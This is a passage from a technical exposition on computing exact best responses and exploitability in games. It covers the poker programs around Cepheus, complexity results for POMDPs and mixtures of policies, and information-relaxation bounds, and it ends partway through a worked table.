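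### Making it work for limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues sped up the calculation in four ways, none of which changes the answer.

The main idea is to walk through a smaller tree that contains only what both players can see. Each node in this public tree records the betting and the public cards. At each node, each player may hold any of up to 1,326 pairs of private cards. B can't see A's cards, so B's reach probabilities are the same whichever pair A holds, and the program can compute them once and use them for all of A's possible hands.

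The program evaluates all of A's hands together instead of one at a time. It passes down the game tree a list with one reach probability for each of B's hands, and passes back a list with one total for each of A's hands. Where A acts, it picks the best action separately for each hand. B's policy may take up many gigabytes, and the program now looks up each probability in it once instead of up to 1,326 times. Johanson and colleagues estimate that the change made the calculation about 110 times faster.

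The second improvement is at the leaves. When all five public cards are on the table, each player could hold any of 1,081 hands, so comparing every hand of A's with every hand of B's takes more than a million comparisons. Because the payoff depends only on which hand is stronger, the program instead sorts the hands by strength and goes through A's hands in order, updating running totals of the weights of B's weaker and stronger hands. If a hand of A's beats hands with a total weight of 0.5 and loses to hands with a total weight of 0.3, and the loser pays 4, the hand contributes $4\times(0.5-0.3)=0.8$.

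These totals still include hands that B can't hold because they contain a card that A already has. For each of A's two cards, the program subtracts the weight of every hand that contains it. It then adds back the weight of the hand that contains both cards, which it subtracted twice. The whole method ran 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair of hands.

The program can also reduce the computation a third way, by grouping deals that differ only in a swap of suits. Before the flop, a two of hearts is as good as a two of spades, and swapping suits throughout a deal doesn't change the strength of any hand. The program therefore works through one deal from each group and multiplies the result by the size of the group, which shrinks the public tree by a factor of 21.5. The answer is correct only if B's policy also treats all the deals in a group the same way.

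Finally, Johanson and colleagues split up the tree so that many processors can work on it at once. The first betting round can lead to the flop in seven ways, and there are 1,755 different flops once equivalent suits are merged. This gives 12,285 subgames for each seat, or 24,570 in total. A processor can solve a subgame knowing only the opponent's reach probabilities at the start of that subgame. Each subgame took about 4.5 minutes, for a total of 76 CPU-days, so 72 processors could finish in just over a day.

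### How exploitable were the best programs?

Johanson and colleagues measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game. The blinds are forced bets that the players make before seeing their cards, and the small blind is half the big blind. The players swap seats after every game. A program that always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, so its exploitability is 750. A program that always raises has an exploitability of 3,698. A strong professional aims to win at least 50 from an opponent.

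They tested programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table also gives each program's average result against Rockhopper, the competition's top-ranked program, with a 95% confidence interval:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | — | 300 |
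| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Four of the programs lost less than 10 to Rockhopper on average, yet their exploitabilities ranged from 135 to 399. The matches hardly revealed these differences because Rockhopper wasn't playing a best response to any of them. PULPO's exploitability was nearly three times that of the least exploitable program, but it won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings against all opponents. Its designers accepted a worse guarantee in return for larger wins against weak players.

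These exploitabilities are for an opponent who knows the program's complete policy in advance. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent without this knowledge is unlikely to win the full amount.

The designers of most of these programs approximately solved a simplified game, or abstraction, in which similar hands count as the same, and used the resulting policy in the real game. Earlier work on toy poker games had shown that a more detailed abstraction could produce a much more exploitable policy. But in limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that adding detail consistently reduced exploitability for each of the four kinds of abstraction they tested.

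With longer training, exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first, then slowly rose over billions of training rounds, even though the policies kept improving in the simplified game. Opponents in the simplified game also treat similar hands as the same, but a real opponent can tell them apart, so a guarantee in the simplified game doesn't carry over to the real one. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

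One version of Polaris, a program that played human professionals in 2008, was trained with its winnings increased by 7%. This should have made its policy worse in the real game, but its exploitability was 227, compared with 235 for the version trained with the real payoffs. The change may have masked some of the errors from the simplification.

A better remedy for overfitting is to simplify the game for only one player. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2012 program, CFR-BR, that searched for the policy with the lowest exploitability in the real game among those that treat similar hands as the same. CFR-BR had an exploitability of 37, compared with 106 for the 2011 version of Hyperborean, which applied the same simplification to both players. Letting the responder use any policy in the real game gives a valid bound, just as restricting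 only one player to the grid did in the Sion–Wolfe game.

### Cepheus

Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015 that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, simplified the game only by merging equivalent suits, which left $1.38\times10^{13}$ information sets, about a thousand times more than in any hidden-information game solved before.

Cepheus computed its policies with CFR⁺, a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). In CFR, two policies play each other repeatedly, and the program tracks the regret for every action in every information set. Regret is the running total of how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there. The program calculates the payoffs by walking the game tree as it would to compute a best response, except that both players follow their current policies. In the next round, it plays each action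 with a probability proportional to its regret and ignores actions with negative regret. If the regrets are 3, 1 and −2, it plays the first action three quarters of the time and the second one quarter.

CFR⁺ resets negative regrets to zero. If an action has a regret of −2 and then does better than the current policy by 1, ordinary CFR raises its regret to −1 and still doesn't play it. CFR⁺ starts from zero, so the regret becomes 1 and the program plays the action in the next round. Tammelin and colleagues found that CFR⁺ needed far fewer rounds than CFR in several smaller games.

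Storing the regrets and the policies would have taken 262 terabytes, so Bowling and colleagues rounded the numbers and compressed them to less than 11 terabytes. They split the game into 110,565 parts and spread these over 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. They stopped after 1,579 rounds of computation, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years, and measured the exploitability with the method from 2011. It was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game.

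This final measurement was essential because they used the policies from the last round, and Tammelin and colleagues had proved only that a weighted average of the policies from all rounds approaches optimal play. The last policies usually did better in experiments, but this had not been proved. The best responses showed exactly how good these policies were, regardless of how the program had found them.

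They also gave bounds on the value of the game. Let A be the dealer, who has an advantage in this game, and count payoffs in thousandths of a big blind. Cepheus has one policy for each seat. When its dealer policy is fixed, the other player's best response still leaves the dealer with 87.7 per game, so $L=87.7$. When its policy for the other seat is fixed, the dealer's best response earns 89.7, so $U=89.7$. Therefore

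$$87.7\;\le\;V\;\le\;89.7.$$

Both bounds are above zero, which proves that the dealer has an advantage.

We can check the exploitability from these bounds. A best responder who plays Cepheus earns $U$ as the dealer and $-L$ in the other seat. Averaged over the two seats, this is

$$\frac{U-L}{2}=\frac{89.7-87.7}{2}=1.0,$$

which matches 0.986 up to rounding. The gap before rounding is twice 0.986, or 1.972. The midpoint, 88.7, is therefore within about 1 of the true value.

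Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because the remaining exploitability is too small for a person to detect by playing. Suppose someone plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always uses the best response to Cepheus. The standard deviation of the result of a single game is about 5 big blinds. After a lifetime of play, luck would put this person at least

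$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{200\times12\times365\times70}}\approx0.00105$$

big blinds per game below their expected winnings about one time in 20. The exploitability of Cepheus is smaller than this, so even a perfect opponent would have at least a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

A match therefore can't measure exploitability this small. After 100,000 ordinary games, the 95% confidence interval for the average result is still about ±31 thousandths of a big blind. Bowling and colleagues also had Cepheus play older programs in longer matches, where each deal was played twice with the seats swapped to reduce luck. The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per game and Polaris lost 22.2, although Hyperborean's exploitability was 441 and Polaris's was 235. CFR-BR and the 2011 version of Hyperborean lost similar amounts, 9.2 and 8.0, although one was nearly three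 times as exploitable as the other.

Cepheus isn't designed to exploit its opponents, but it still profits from their mistakes. Among members of the public who played at least 500 games against it online, even the best fifth lost an average of 87 per game. Its policies also settle some old arguments between poker players. When it acts first as the dealer, for example, it raises or folds and almost never just calls.

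### Exact exploitability in 2025 and 2026

Recent exact calculations cover much smaller games than limit hold'em, though these are still large by the standards of machine-learning research. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that computes exact exploitability for five games. One is Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players take turns bidding on how many dice show a given number. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell must pick again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the "abrupt" ones.

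| Game | States | Information sets | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |
| Dark Hex (3 by 3) | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex (3 by 3) | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |

Each calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on ordinary hardware. In Liar's Dice, all the bids are public, so the program can work through the public states much as Johanson and colleagues did. In the other games, where the moves themselves are hidden, the program represents policies as sequences of actions, computes payoffs as needed instead of storing them, and divides the 81 possible pairs of opening moves among several processors.

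Rudolph and colleagues used the software to compare learning methods over 7,000 training runs. General-purpose methods that gradually adjust a policy did at least as well as methods designed for games, including one that extends double oracle with learned best responses. The researchers note that they tested only five games and that longer training might change the results. *NashDreamer* uses the same software for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. It first computes a trained neural network's action probabilities in every information set, so the calculation measures the exploitability of the complete policy.

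Exact best-response calculations are also possible for parts of no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) solves games and computes exact best responses on a graphics processor. Its tests include a no-limit endgame that starts from the turn and has 83,040 information sets. *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses exact best responses in two such endgames to test simplifications that a language model helped to design. With hands sorted into 100 groups, the resulting policies were up to 62% less exploitable than policies based on a standard measure of hand strength.

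The full no-limit game is far too large to compute an exact best response. Limit hold'em has about $3.19\times10^{14}$ information sets before merging equivalent suits, while the no-limit version has $6.38\times10^{161}$, as Carnegie Mellon poker researcher Tuomas Sandholm told Inside Science. For no-limit, researchers still use substitutes such as local best response, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability, as *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) explains.

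## Why the best response is often intractable

Fixing one player's policy always leaves a one-player problem, but that problem may be too hard to solve exactly. It can have too many states. Even with few states, it can be hard if the responder can't see the game's current state, doesn't know which policy the opponent has drawn, or forgets earlier information.

### Too many states

An algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of states is useful only if we can list the states. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) states its polynomial bound for MDPs given as a full table of transition probabilities. Most games are instead described by short rules. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) gives chess and Go as examples of games with simple rules and enormous numbers of states.

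*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that $M$ yes/no facts give $2^M$ states, although the length of the written rules often grows only in proportion to $M$.

Suppose 60 computers form a ring, and each is either infected or clean. Every night, A attacks one computer and B repairs one. A computer's chance of being infected the next day depends on whether it is infected now, whether each of its two neighbours is, whether A attacked it and whether B repaired it. These five yes/no facts have 32 combinations, so 60 tables with 32 probabilities each, or 1,920 numbers, describe the whole game. But the game has $2^{60}$ states, or about $1.15\times10^{18}$. If B always repairs the lowest-numbered infected computer, B's policy takes one line to write down, but A's MDP still has all $2^{60}$ states. At a billion states per second, one round of value iteration would take more than 36 years. With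 ten more computers, it would take about a thousand times longer.

*Factored Value Iteration Converges* (2008) calls problems with such short descriptions factored MDPs. Their values are usually harder to break into small parts than their rules are. An infection can eventually spread from any computer to any other, so the value of a state may depend on all 60 computers at once.

No general method can avoid this problem. Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that, for compactly described problems, deciding whether a plan can reach a goal with sufficient probability is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its hardest members, the EXPTIME-complete problems, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

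A one-player game about checking a computation shows where the difficulty comes from. Player A claims what one memory cell contains at the end of a computation that runs for $2^n$ steps. In the standard model of a computer, this depends only on three cells one step earlier, so A must also say what those three contained. Chance picks one of the three, and A must justify that claim in the same way, and so on back to the first step, where the claim is checked against the computation's input.

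If the first claim is true, A wins for certain by always telling the truth. If it is false, at least one of the three supporting claims is false at every step, so chance may follow the false claims all the way back and A may lose. The state only has to record the current claim, which takes little more than $2n$ yes/no facts. But working out whether A can win for certain requires the result of an exponentially long computation.

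A long horizon can have a similar effect. A horizon of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write but a million backward rounds to solve. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) shows that finding an optimal policy is EXPTIME-hard when the horizon is given in binary, even though each round covers only the original states. This rarely matters in practice, since a computer can easily do a million rounds over 110 states, but the number of combinations of facts is an obstacle in most realistic games.

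### Beliefs about a hidden state

If A can't see the state, A can still work out how likely each state is. This list of probabilities is A's belief state. It contains everything about the past that matters for A's decisions. Write $b(s)$ for the probability that A gives to state $s$, and $q(o\mid s',a)$ for the chance of receiving signal $o$ after playing $a$ and reaching $s'$. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

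$$b'(s')=\frac{q(o\mid s',a)\sum_s p^\sigma(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}q(o\mid s'',a)\sum_s p^\sigma(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}.$$

In Kuhn's poker, the weights of 1/12 for the jack and 1/6 for the king correspond to beliefs of 1/3 and 2/3.

We can also hide the second state in the two-period game. Suppose A sees neither that state nor B's first action nor the first payoff, but gets a signal that names the right state 80% of the time. As before, B plays left with probability 0.6 in the first period. In the second, B plays left in state 2 and right in state 3. If A starts with the top row, the chance of state 2 is 0.64. If the signal then names state 3, this chance falls to

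$$\frac{0.2\times0.64}{0.2\times0.64+0.8\times0.36}\approx0.31.$$

If state 2 has probability $p$, the top row is worth $8p-10(1-p)=18p-10$ and the bottom row is worth $10p-11(1-p)=21p-11$. The bottom row is better if $p$ is above 1/3, so A should now play the top row. If the signal indicates state 2, $p$ rises to 0.88 and A should play the bottom row. By backward induction, the best response starts with the bottom row and earns 5.31, compared with 4.07 for starting with the top row and 5.6 when A can see the state.

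A POMDP is thus an MDP whose states are beliefs. There are infinitely many beliefs, so a program can't list them. In the last period of the example, the best payoff is the higher of two straight lines in $p$. With more periods, there is one line for every plan, which specifies what to do after each sequence of signals. With two actions and two signals, there are eight plans for two periods, about two billion for five and $2^{1023}$ for ten. A program can discard plans that are never best, but too many may remain.

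### Hard problems with few states

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that solving a POMDP for the expected total payoff over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, even if the horizon is no longer than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and its hardest problems are even less likely than the hardest in NP to have polynomial-time algorithms. Littman's compactly described problems are also PSPACE-complete if plans are limited to polynomially many steps.

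A puzzle about logical formulas shows how a problem with so few states can be so hard. The puzzle has 100 yes/no variables and 400 clauses. Each clause lists three settings, such as "$x_1$ is yes, $x_5$ is no, $x_8$ is yes", and holds if at least one matches the variables' final values. Chance picks a clause without showing it to A. A and chance then take turns setting the variables in order, and A sees every setting that chance makes. A wins if the hidden clause holds.

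The state needs to record only the secret clause, the next variable, the last setting and whether the clause already holds, so fewer than 200,000 states are enough. If A could see the clause, this would be an easy MDP. Because A can't, A wins for certain only by making all 400 clauses hold, whatever the chance moves are. Deciding whether this is possible is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. If A sets all the variables alone and sees nothing, the problem is satisfiability, which is NP-complete. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that POMDPs without any signals are NP-complete.

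They also show that, even after unlimited computation beforehand, a player most likely can't carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory during play.

Restricting A to simple policies makes the problem somewhat easier. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best policy with a short description is complete for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, a class between NP and PSPACE. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke (2024), in *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*, prove that even approximating what A can achieve without memory is NP-hard. Their proof uses problems in which chance picks a hidden starting state and every later move is deterministic. But the payoff of the best simple policy may not be a valid upper bound on $V$.

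These results are consistent with the tree walk in poker, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree, because the tree can be exponentially larger than the POMDP's description. The description lists states, while the tree lists histories. With two actions and two signals, there are $4^T$ histories after $T$ periods, which is about a million after ten periods and $10^{18}$ after thirty. A tree walk would solve the formula puzzle exactly, but chance alone can set its 50 variables in more than $10^{15}$ ways. Limit hold'em also has short rules and a huge tree.

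The formula puzzle is a worst case, and ordinary POMDPs may have structure that makes them easier. But in practice the number of histories often grows rapidly, which soon makes an exact tree walk impossible as games get longer.

### Infinite horizons

When the game has no last period, hidden information can make the problem impossible for any algorithm to solve. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) considers whether a player can reach a target with probability at least ½. This question is in both NP and coNP for two players who see everything, but it is undecidable for one player who sees only signals, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. A one-player problem with a hidden state can therefore be harder than a two-player game in which both players see the state.

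Emil Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle from the 1940s, can show why the best response is often intractable. We have an unlimited supply of several kinds of domino, each with one string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The problem is to decide whether we can lay one or more dominoes in a row so that the top halves spell the same string as the bottom halves, and it is undecidable.

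A POMDP can store the two strings in the probabilities of two hidden coins. Suppose the first coin shows heads with probability $x$ and the second with probability $y$, both initially ½. If an action leaves the first coin alone half the time and otherwise turns it to tails, $x$ becomes $x/2$, which puts a 0 in front of its binary digits. If the action turns it to heads instead, $x$ becomes $x/2+1/2$, which puts a 1 in front. For each kind of domino, A has an action that puts the top string in front of the digits of $x$ and the bottom string in front of the digits of $y$.

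A never sees the coins, and has to lay at least one domino before stopping. Chance then picks one of the coins. The trial succeeds if it's the first coin and shows heads, or the second coin and shows tails. The probability of success is

$$t=\frac{x+(1-y)}{2},$$

which is ½ only if the two strings match. Now let A's actions control two separate copies of the trial, and let A win if the first copy succeeds and the second fails. A's chance of winning is $t(1-t)$, which is ¼ if $t=½$ and lower otherwise. A can therefore win with probability at least ¼ exactly when the domino puzzle has a solution. The game has only four hidden coins, but an algorithm that could always solve such games would also solve Post's problem.

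*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) adapts a similar result about machines with random transitions to prove that it is undecidable whether an infinite-horizon POMDP has a policy that beats a given threshold. The result covers discounted totals, undiscounted totals, long-run averages and the probability of avoiding a bad state.

Undecidability matters less when payoffs are discounted, because we can still approximate the answer. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, everything after the first $n$ periods is worth at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the total can't exceed 100, and everything after period 459 is worth less than 1. We could solve the first 459 periods and add 1 to get a valid upper bound. The obstacle is then the computation needed to solve a POMDP with 459 periods. Without discounting, there is no such cut-off, and Madani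 and colleagues show that approximation can be undecidable too.

An optimal policy may also need unlimited memory. In *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) instead search for the best policy with a fixed number of memory states. This search is still intractable in general, but they find that extra structure in the problem or the policy can make it much easier.

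### Mixtures of policies

Hidden information can come from the fixed policy even if both players see the whole state of the game. Suppose the players repeat matching pennies, and B tosses a coin before the first round to choose between two policies. In every round, B shows heads with probability 0.7 under one policy and 0.3 under the other. A knows both policies but doesn't know which one B is using.

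After B has shown heads $h$ times and tails $t$ times, the odds that B is using the first policy are $(7/3)^{h-t}$ to 1. After three heads and one tail, for example, the odds are 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.84. A's best response is to show whichever side B has shown more often. In the long run A wins 70% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average of 0.4 per round.

A must track $h-t$, which can be any whole number, so no fixed number of memory states is enough, even though neither of B's policies uses any memory. Replacing the mixture with its average would hide this, because the average policy shows heads half the time and never concedes anything. Zhu and Lin claim that in a repeated game, A earns the same against a mixture of stationary policies as against their average. Their proof considers only replies that ignore past play, and this example shows that the claim is false when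 A learns from it.

For games with several states, Zhu and Lin show that responding to a mixture of constant-memory policies reduces to solving an infinite-horizon POMDP with discounted payoffs. The POMDP's state consists of the game's state, the recent history and the policy B has drawn, and only B's policy is hidden. In matching pennies, A learns B's policy equally fast whatever A plays. In other games, A may have to give up some payoff now to find out which policy B is using, and to respond optimally A must weigh this loss against the later gain.

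This POMDP is a contextual MDP, meaning that the hidden part of its state never changes during play. Zhu and Lin prove that solving contextual MDPs is exactly as hard as responding to mixtures, but whether they are as hard as other POMDPs is an open question. In practice, planning methods run much faster if they use the fact that most of the state is visible.

Mixtures are common in practice because double oracle produces them. If a mixture contains hundreds of policies and the game is long, the responder may need to track hundreds of probabilities.

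### Policies given as programs

A best response to a single policy with a small memory is easy to compute, because we can add the memory to the state. Finding a best response to a mixture of such policies can be NP-hard. Suppose B's mixture contains one policy for each clause of a Boolean formula with 100 variables. Each policy treats A's first 100 actions as values of the variables, then gives A a payoff of 1 in every later round if its clause holds and 0 otherwise. About 200 memory states are enough for each policy, and A learns nothing from B's actions until all the variables are set. If B picks a policy at random, A can guarantee a payoff of 1 in every later round only by finding values that satisfy every clause, which is the satisfiability problem.

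Elchanan Ben-Porath studied mixtures of this kind in 1990 using finite automata, machines with a fixed number of memory states. In 1992, Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding a best response even to a single automaton is NP-complete if the responder's automaton also has a size limit. Without the limit, the problem takes polynomial time. The limit makes it harder because the responder has to use the same state in different situations, so each choice affects all of them.

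An ordinary program can have far more memory settings than an automaton we could write out. A program with 64 bits of memory has $2^{64}$ settings, so adding its memory to the state may create the same problem as in the ring of computers.

If memory has no limit, a best response may exist that no program can carry out. Zhu and Lin credit results of this kind to Vicki Knoblauch in 1994 and to John Nachbar and William Zame in 1996. In a simple example, all possible programs are numbered, and A answers yes or no in every round. B gradually runs all the programs, giving each its own number as input. If program $n$ ever outputs the answer that A gave in round $n$, B penalizes A.

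A can avoid every penalty because at least one of the two answers is safe in each round. But suppose some program $k$ computed a safe answer for every round. If A used it, A's answer in round $k$ would be program $k$'s own output, which B would penalise. So no program can play A's best response, even though B's policy is itself a program.

The upper bound is easy to compute in this example because it is the payoff without penalties. With discounting, truncating the horizon also works for other programs, if we have enough compute to run them. These constructions are artificial, but Zhu and Lin suspect that a mixture of just a few constant-memory policies could make the best response undecidable. Their suspicion depends on the unproved belief that contextual MDPs are as hard as other POMDPs.

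### Players who forget

The tree walk needs perfect recall. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that without it, finding a best response is hard even in a small tree.

In another version of the formula puzzle, chance picks one of the 400 clauses and A sets its three variables one at a time. A sees only the name of the current variable and forgets the earlier ones, so A has to give $x_5$ the same value whichever clause was picked. The tree has only 3,200 leaves, but the best value for $x_5$ depends on the values A gives other variables, and those depend on the value of $x_5$. A tree walk therefore can't settle the values one by one in any order.

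Approximation can also be hard. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that it is NP-complete to tell whether some policy reaches a target payoff or every policy misses it by at least $\varepsilon$, for any fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1/8.

A deterministic reply may no longer be enough either. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which A passes up to three junctions that look the same and can't remember how many are already behind. Leaving at the third junction pays 10, going past all three pays 1, and leaving earlier pays nothing. A deterministic policy earns at most 1. If A continues with probability $x$ each time, the expected payoff is

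$$10x^2(1-x)+x^3,$$

which reaches about 1.83 at $x=20/27$.

This problem arises for a team that can't communicate, because each member lacks information the others have, and in simplified games that drop earlier information to save space. A single player with a good memory doesn't face it. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, finished only on tiny examples. Faster methods handled much larger ones, but they may stop at a policy that isn't a best response, even though small changes can't improve it.

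### Policies that search

Some programs work out each move during play by searching through possible continuations, instead of storing a policy. To compute an exact best response to such a program, we need its action probabilities in every situation the responder can bring about, including many that would never occur in a normal match.

In the waste-inspection game with ten sites, a program that takes one second per decision could cover all 110 states in less than two minutes. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has about six million information sets, which would take 69 days. Limit hold'em has $1.38\times10^{13}$ information sets after merging equivalent suits. About half belong to each player, so covering one player's policy would take more than 200,000 years. Cepheus avoided this computation because its policy was already stored. More processors would reduce the time by handling different situations at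 once, but few projects could use enough of them for a game as large as hold'em.

If the search uses random simulations, each query returns an action but not the probability of choosing it. Estimating a probability near ½ to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 queries. The estimates still contain sampling error, so the best response to the estimated policy may not give a valid bound for the real policy.

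The policy may not be a fixed function of the current situation. A program that keeps results from earlier searches has a large memory, which we would have to add to the state. If it stops searching after a set time, its choices can also depend on the computer's speed. To compute an exact bound, we first have to fix the amount of search, the source of randomness and what the program keeps between moves.

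## Safe bounds when the best response cannot be computed

If a best response is too hard to compute, we can give the responder powers that the rules don't allow but that make the problem easier to solve. The result is still a valid bound on the value, though it may be looser.

### Strengthening the responder

Fix B's policy. The upper bound $U$ is the most A can earn against it with any legal policy. If we also let A use policies that the rules forbid, A can still use all the legal ones, so the maximum can't fall. Call the new maximum $U_{\text{up}}$. In the same way, extra policies for B against A's fixed policy can only lower the minimum, from $L$ to some $L_{\text{low}}$. Together with the earlier bounds, this gives

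$$L_{\text{low}}\;\le\;L\;\le\;V\;\le\;U\;\le\;U_{\text{up}}.$$

In the two-period game, the exact bounds for the two 0.6 mixes are 4.4 and 5.6. If A can see B's first column before picking a row, A gets 6 by answering left with the top row and 8 by answering right with the bottom row, so $U_{\text{up}}=0.6\times6+0.4\times8=6.8$. If B can see A's first row instead, B holds A to 2 after the top row and 4 after the bottom row, so $L_{\text{low}}=0.6\times2+0.4\times4=2.8$. The interval from 2.8 to 6.8 is wider than the exact one, but it still contains the value, 5.

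Only the responder may get extra power. If the fixed policy used forbidden information, the bound could be wrong, as it was when B's rule in matching pennies depended on A's hidden coin. If both players get extra information, the result is the value of a different game, which may be above or below $V$.

The two policies' exploitabilities add up to $U-L$, which is at most $U_{\text{up}}-L_{\text{low}}$, so each policy is still within $U_{\text{up}}-L_{\text{low}}$ of optimal. But a wide interval no longer proves that the policies are poor, because most of the width may come from the extra power.

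### Seeing the future

An information relaxation lets the responder learn random outcomes earlier than the rules allow. Martin Haugh and Leonid Kogan, and independently L. C. G. Rogers, first used the idea to bound the price of American options, which the holder can exercise at any time before they expire. In 2007 Rogers extended it to MDPs, revealing the whole future. Brown, Smith and Sun developed a more general version that can also reveal only part of the future in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2010). Haugh and Wang pointed out that it applies directly to games, because fixing one player's policy leaves the other with a stochastic dynamic program.

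The first step is to separate chance from the responder's actions. For each period, we draw a number $w$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and $w$ and the action together determine the next state. In the two-period game, if A's row leads to state 2 with probability $p$, the game moves to state 2 when $w$ is below $p$ and to state 3 otherwise. We call a complete list of draws a scenario.

We let the responder see the whole scenario before play starts. Nothing is then random, so the responder only has to find the best sequence of actions. We solve this deterministic problem for many random scenarios and average the results.

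Against B's 0.6 mix, the top row pays A 1.6 on average in the first period and leads to state 2 if $w$ is below 0.64. The bottom row pays 6.8 and leads to state 2 if $w$ is below 0.44. States 2 and 3 are worth 10 and −10 to A. There are only three kinds of scenario, so we can work out the average exactly:

| Draw | Probability | Total with top | Total with bottom | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
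| below 0.44 | 0.44 | 11.6 | 16.8 | bottom |
| 0.44 to 0.64 | 0.20 | 11.6 | −3.2 | top |
| above 0.64 | 0.36 | −8.4 | −3.2 | bottom |

$$U_{\text{up}}=0.44\times16.8+0.20\times11.6-0.36\times3.2=8.56.$$

For the lower bound, A plays the top row with probability 0.6 and B sees the draw. The left column pays A 3.6 on average and leads to state 2 if $w$ is below 0.58, while the right column pays 3.8 and leads there if $w$ is below 0.53. B picks the right column only when the draw is between these two numbers, and A gets 13.6, −6.2 or −6.4. The average is

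$$L_{\text{low}}=0.53\times13.6-0.05\times6.2-0.42\times6.4=4.21.$$

Foresight is worth much more to A than to B here, because A's choice affects the next state in 20% of scenarios and B's in only 5%.

The upper bound of 8.56 is poor, since even always picking the right-hand column in the first period would give B an exact bound of 8. The bound can be worse in other games. If B tosses a coin every round in matching pennies, a player who foresees the tosses wins every round, although the true best response only breaks even. In the waste-inspection game, the bound is infinite, as it was for a pure inspection policy.

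In *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, a review with the same title as the earlier paper, Brown and Smith (2022) also find that bounds from perfect foresight alone are often quite weak. Computer scientists still use such "hindsight bounds" to prove that an algorithm always achieves at least, say, half of the best possible result.

### Charging for foresight

To tighten the bound, we subtract a penalty from A's payoff that offsets the benefit of foresight. Write $R(a,w)$ for A's total payoff from the action sequence $a$ in scenario $w$, and $z(a,w)$ for the penalty. The penalty can be any function for which

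$$\mathbb{E}[z(\pi,w)]\le 0\quad\text{for every legal policy }\pi.$$

So a player who follows the rules pays nothing on average, while one who uses the early information may have to pay. Let $\pi^*$ be A's true best response. Then

$$U=\mathbb{E}[R(\pi^*,w)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[R(\pi^*,w)-z(\pi^*,w)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\{R(a,w)-z(a,w)\}\Big]=U_{\text{up}}.$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi^*$ is legal and its average penalty is at most zero. The second holds because a player who sees the scenario can do at least as well in it as $\pi^*$ does. This result is called weak duality, and the proof doesn't require knowing $\pi^*$. For B's best response, we add the penalty to A's payoff instead of subtracting it, and take the minimum in each scenario.

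Brown and colleagues give a simple way to build a valid penalty. Start with any guess $h(s)$ at what each state is worth to the responder. For period $t$, charge

$$z_t=\gamma^{t+1}\Big(h(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

This is how much better the next state is than expected, according to the guess. A legal player must act before knowing the draw, so these amounts average zero for that player. A player who picks an action because it does well under that draw has to give back the expected gain.

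Haugh and Wang use guesses of 8 for state 2 and −8 for state 3. The top row leads to state 2 with probability 0.64, so the average guess is $0.64\times8-0.36\times8=2.24$. For the bottom row it is −0.96. If A plays top and reaches state 2, the penalty is $8-2.24=5.76$, which reduces A's total from 11.6 to 5.84. The other totals follow in the same way:

| Draw | Probability | Top, after penalty | Bottom, after penalty | A's choice |
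|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.44 | 0.44 | 5.84 | 7.84 | bottom |
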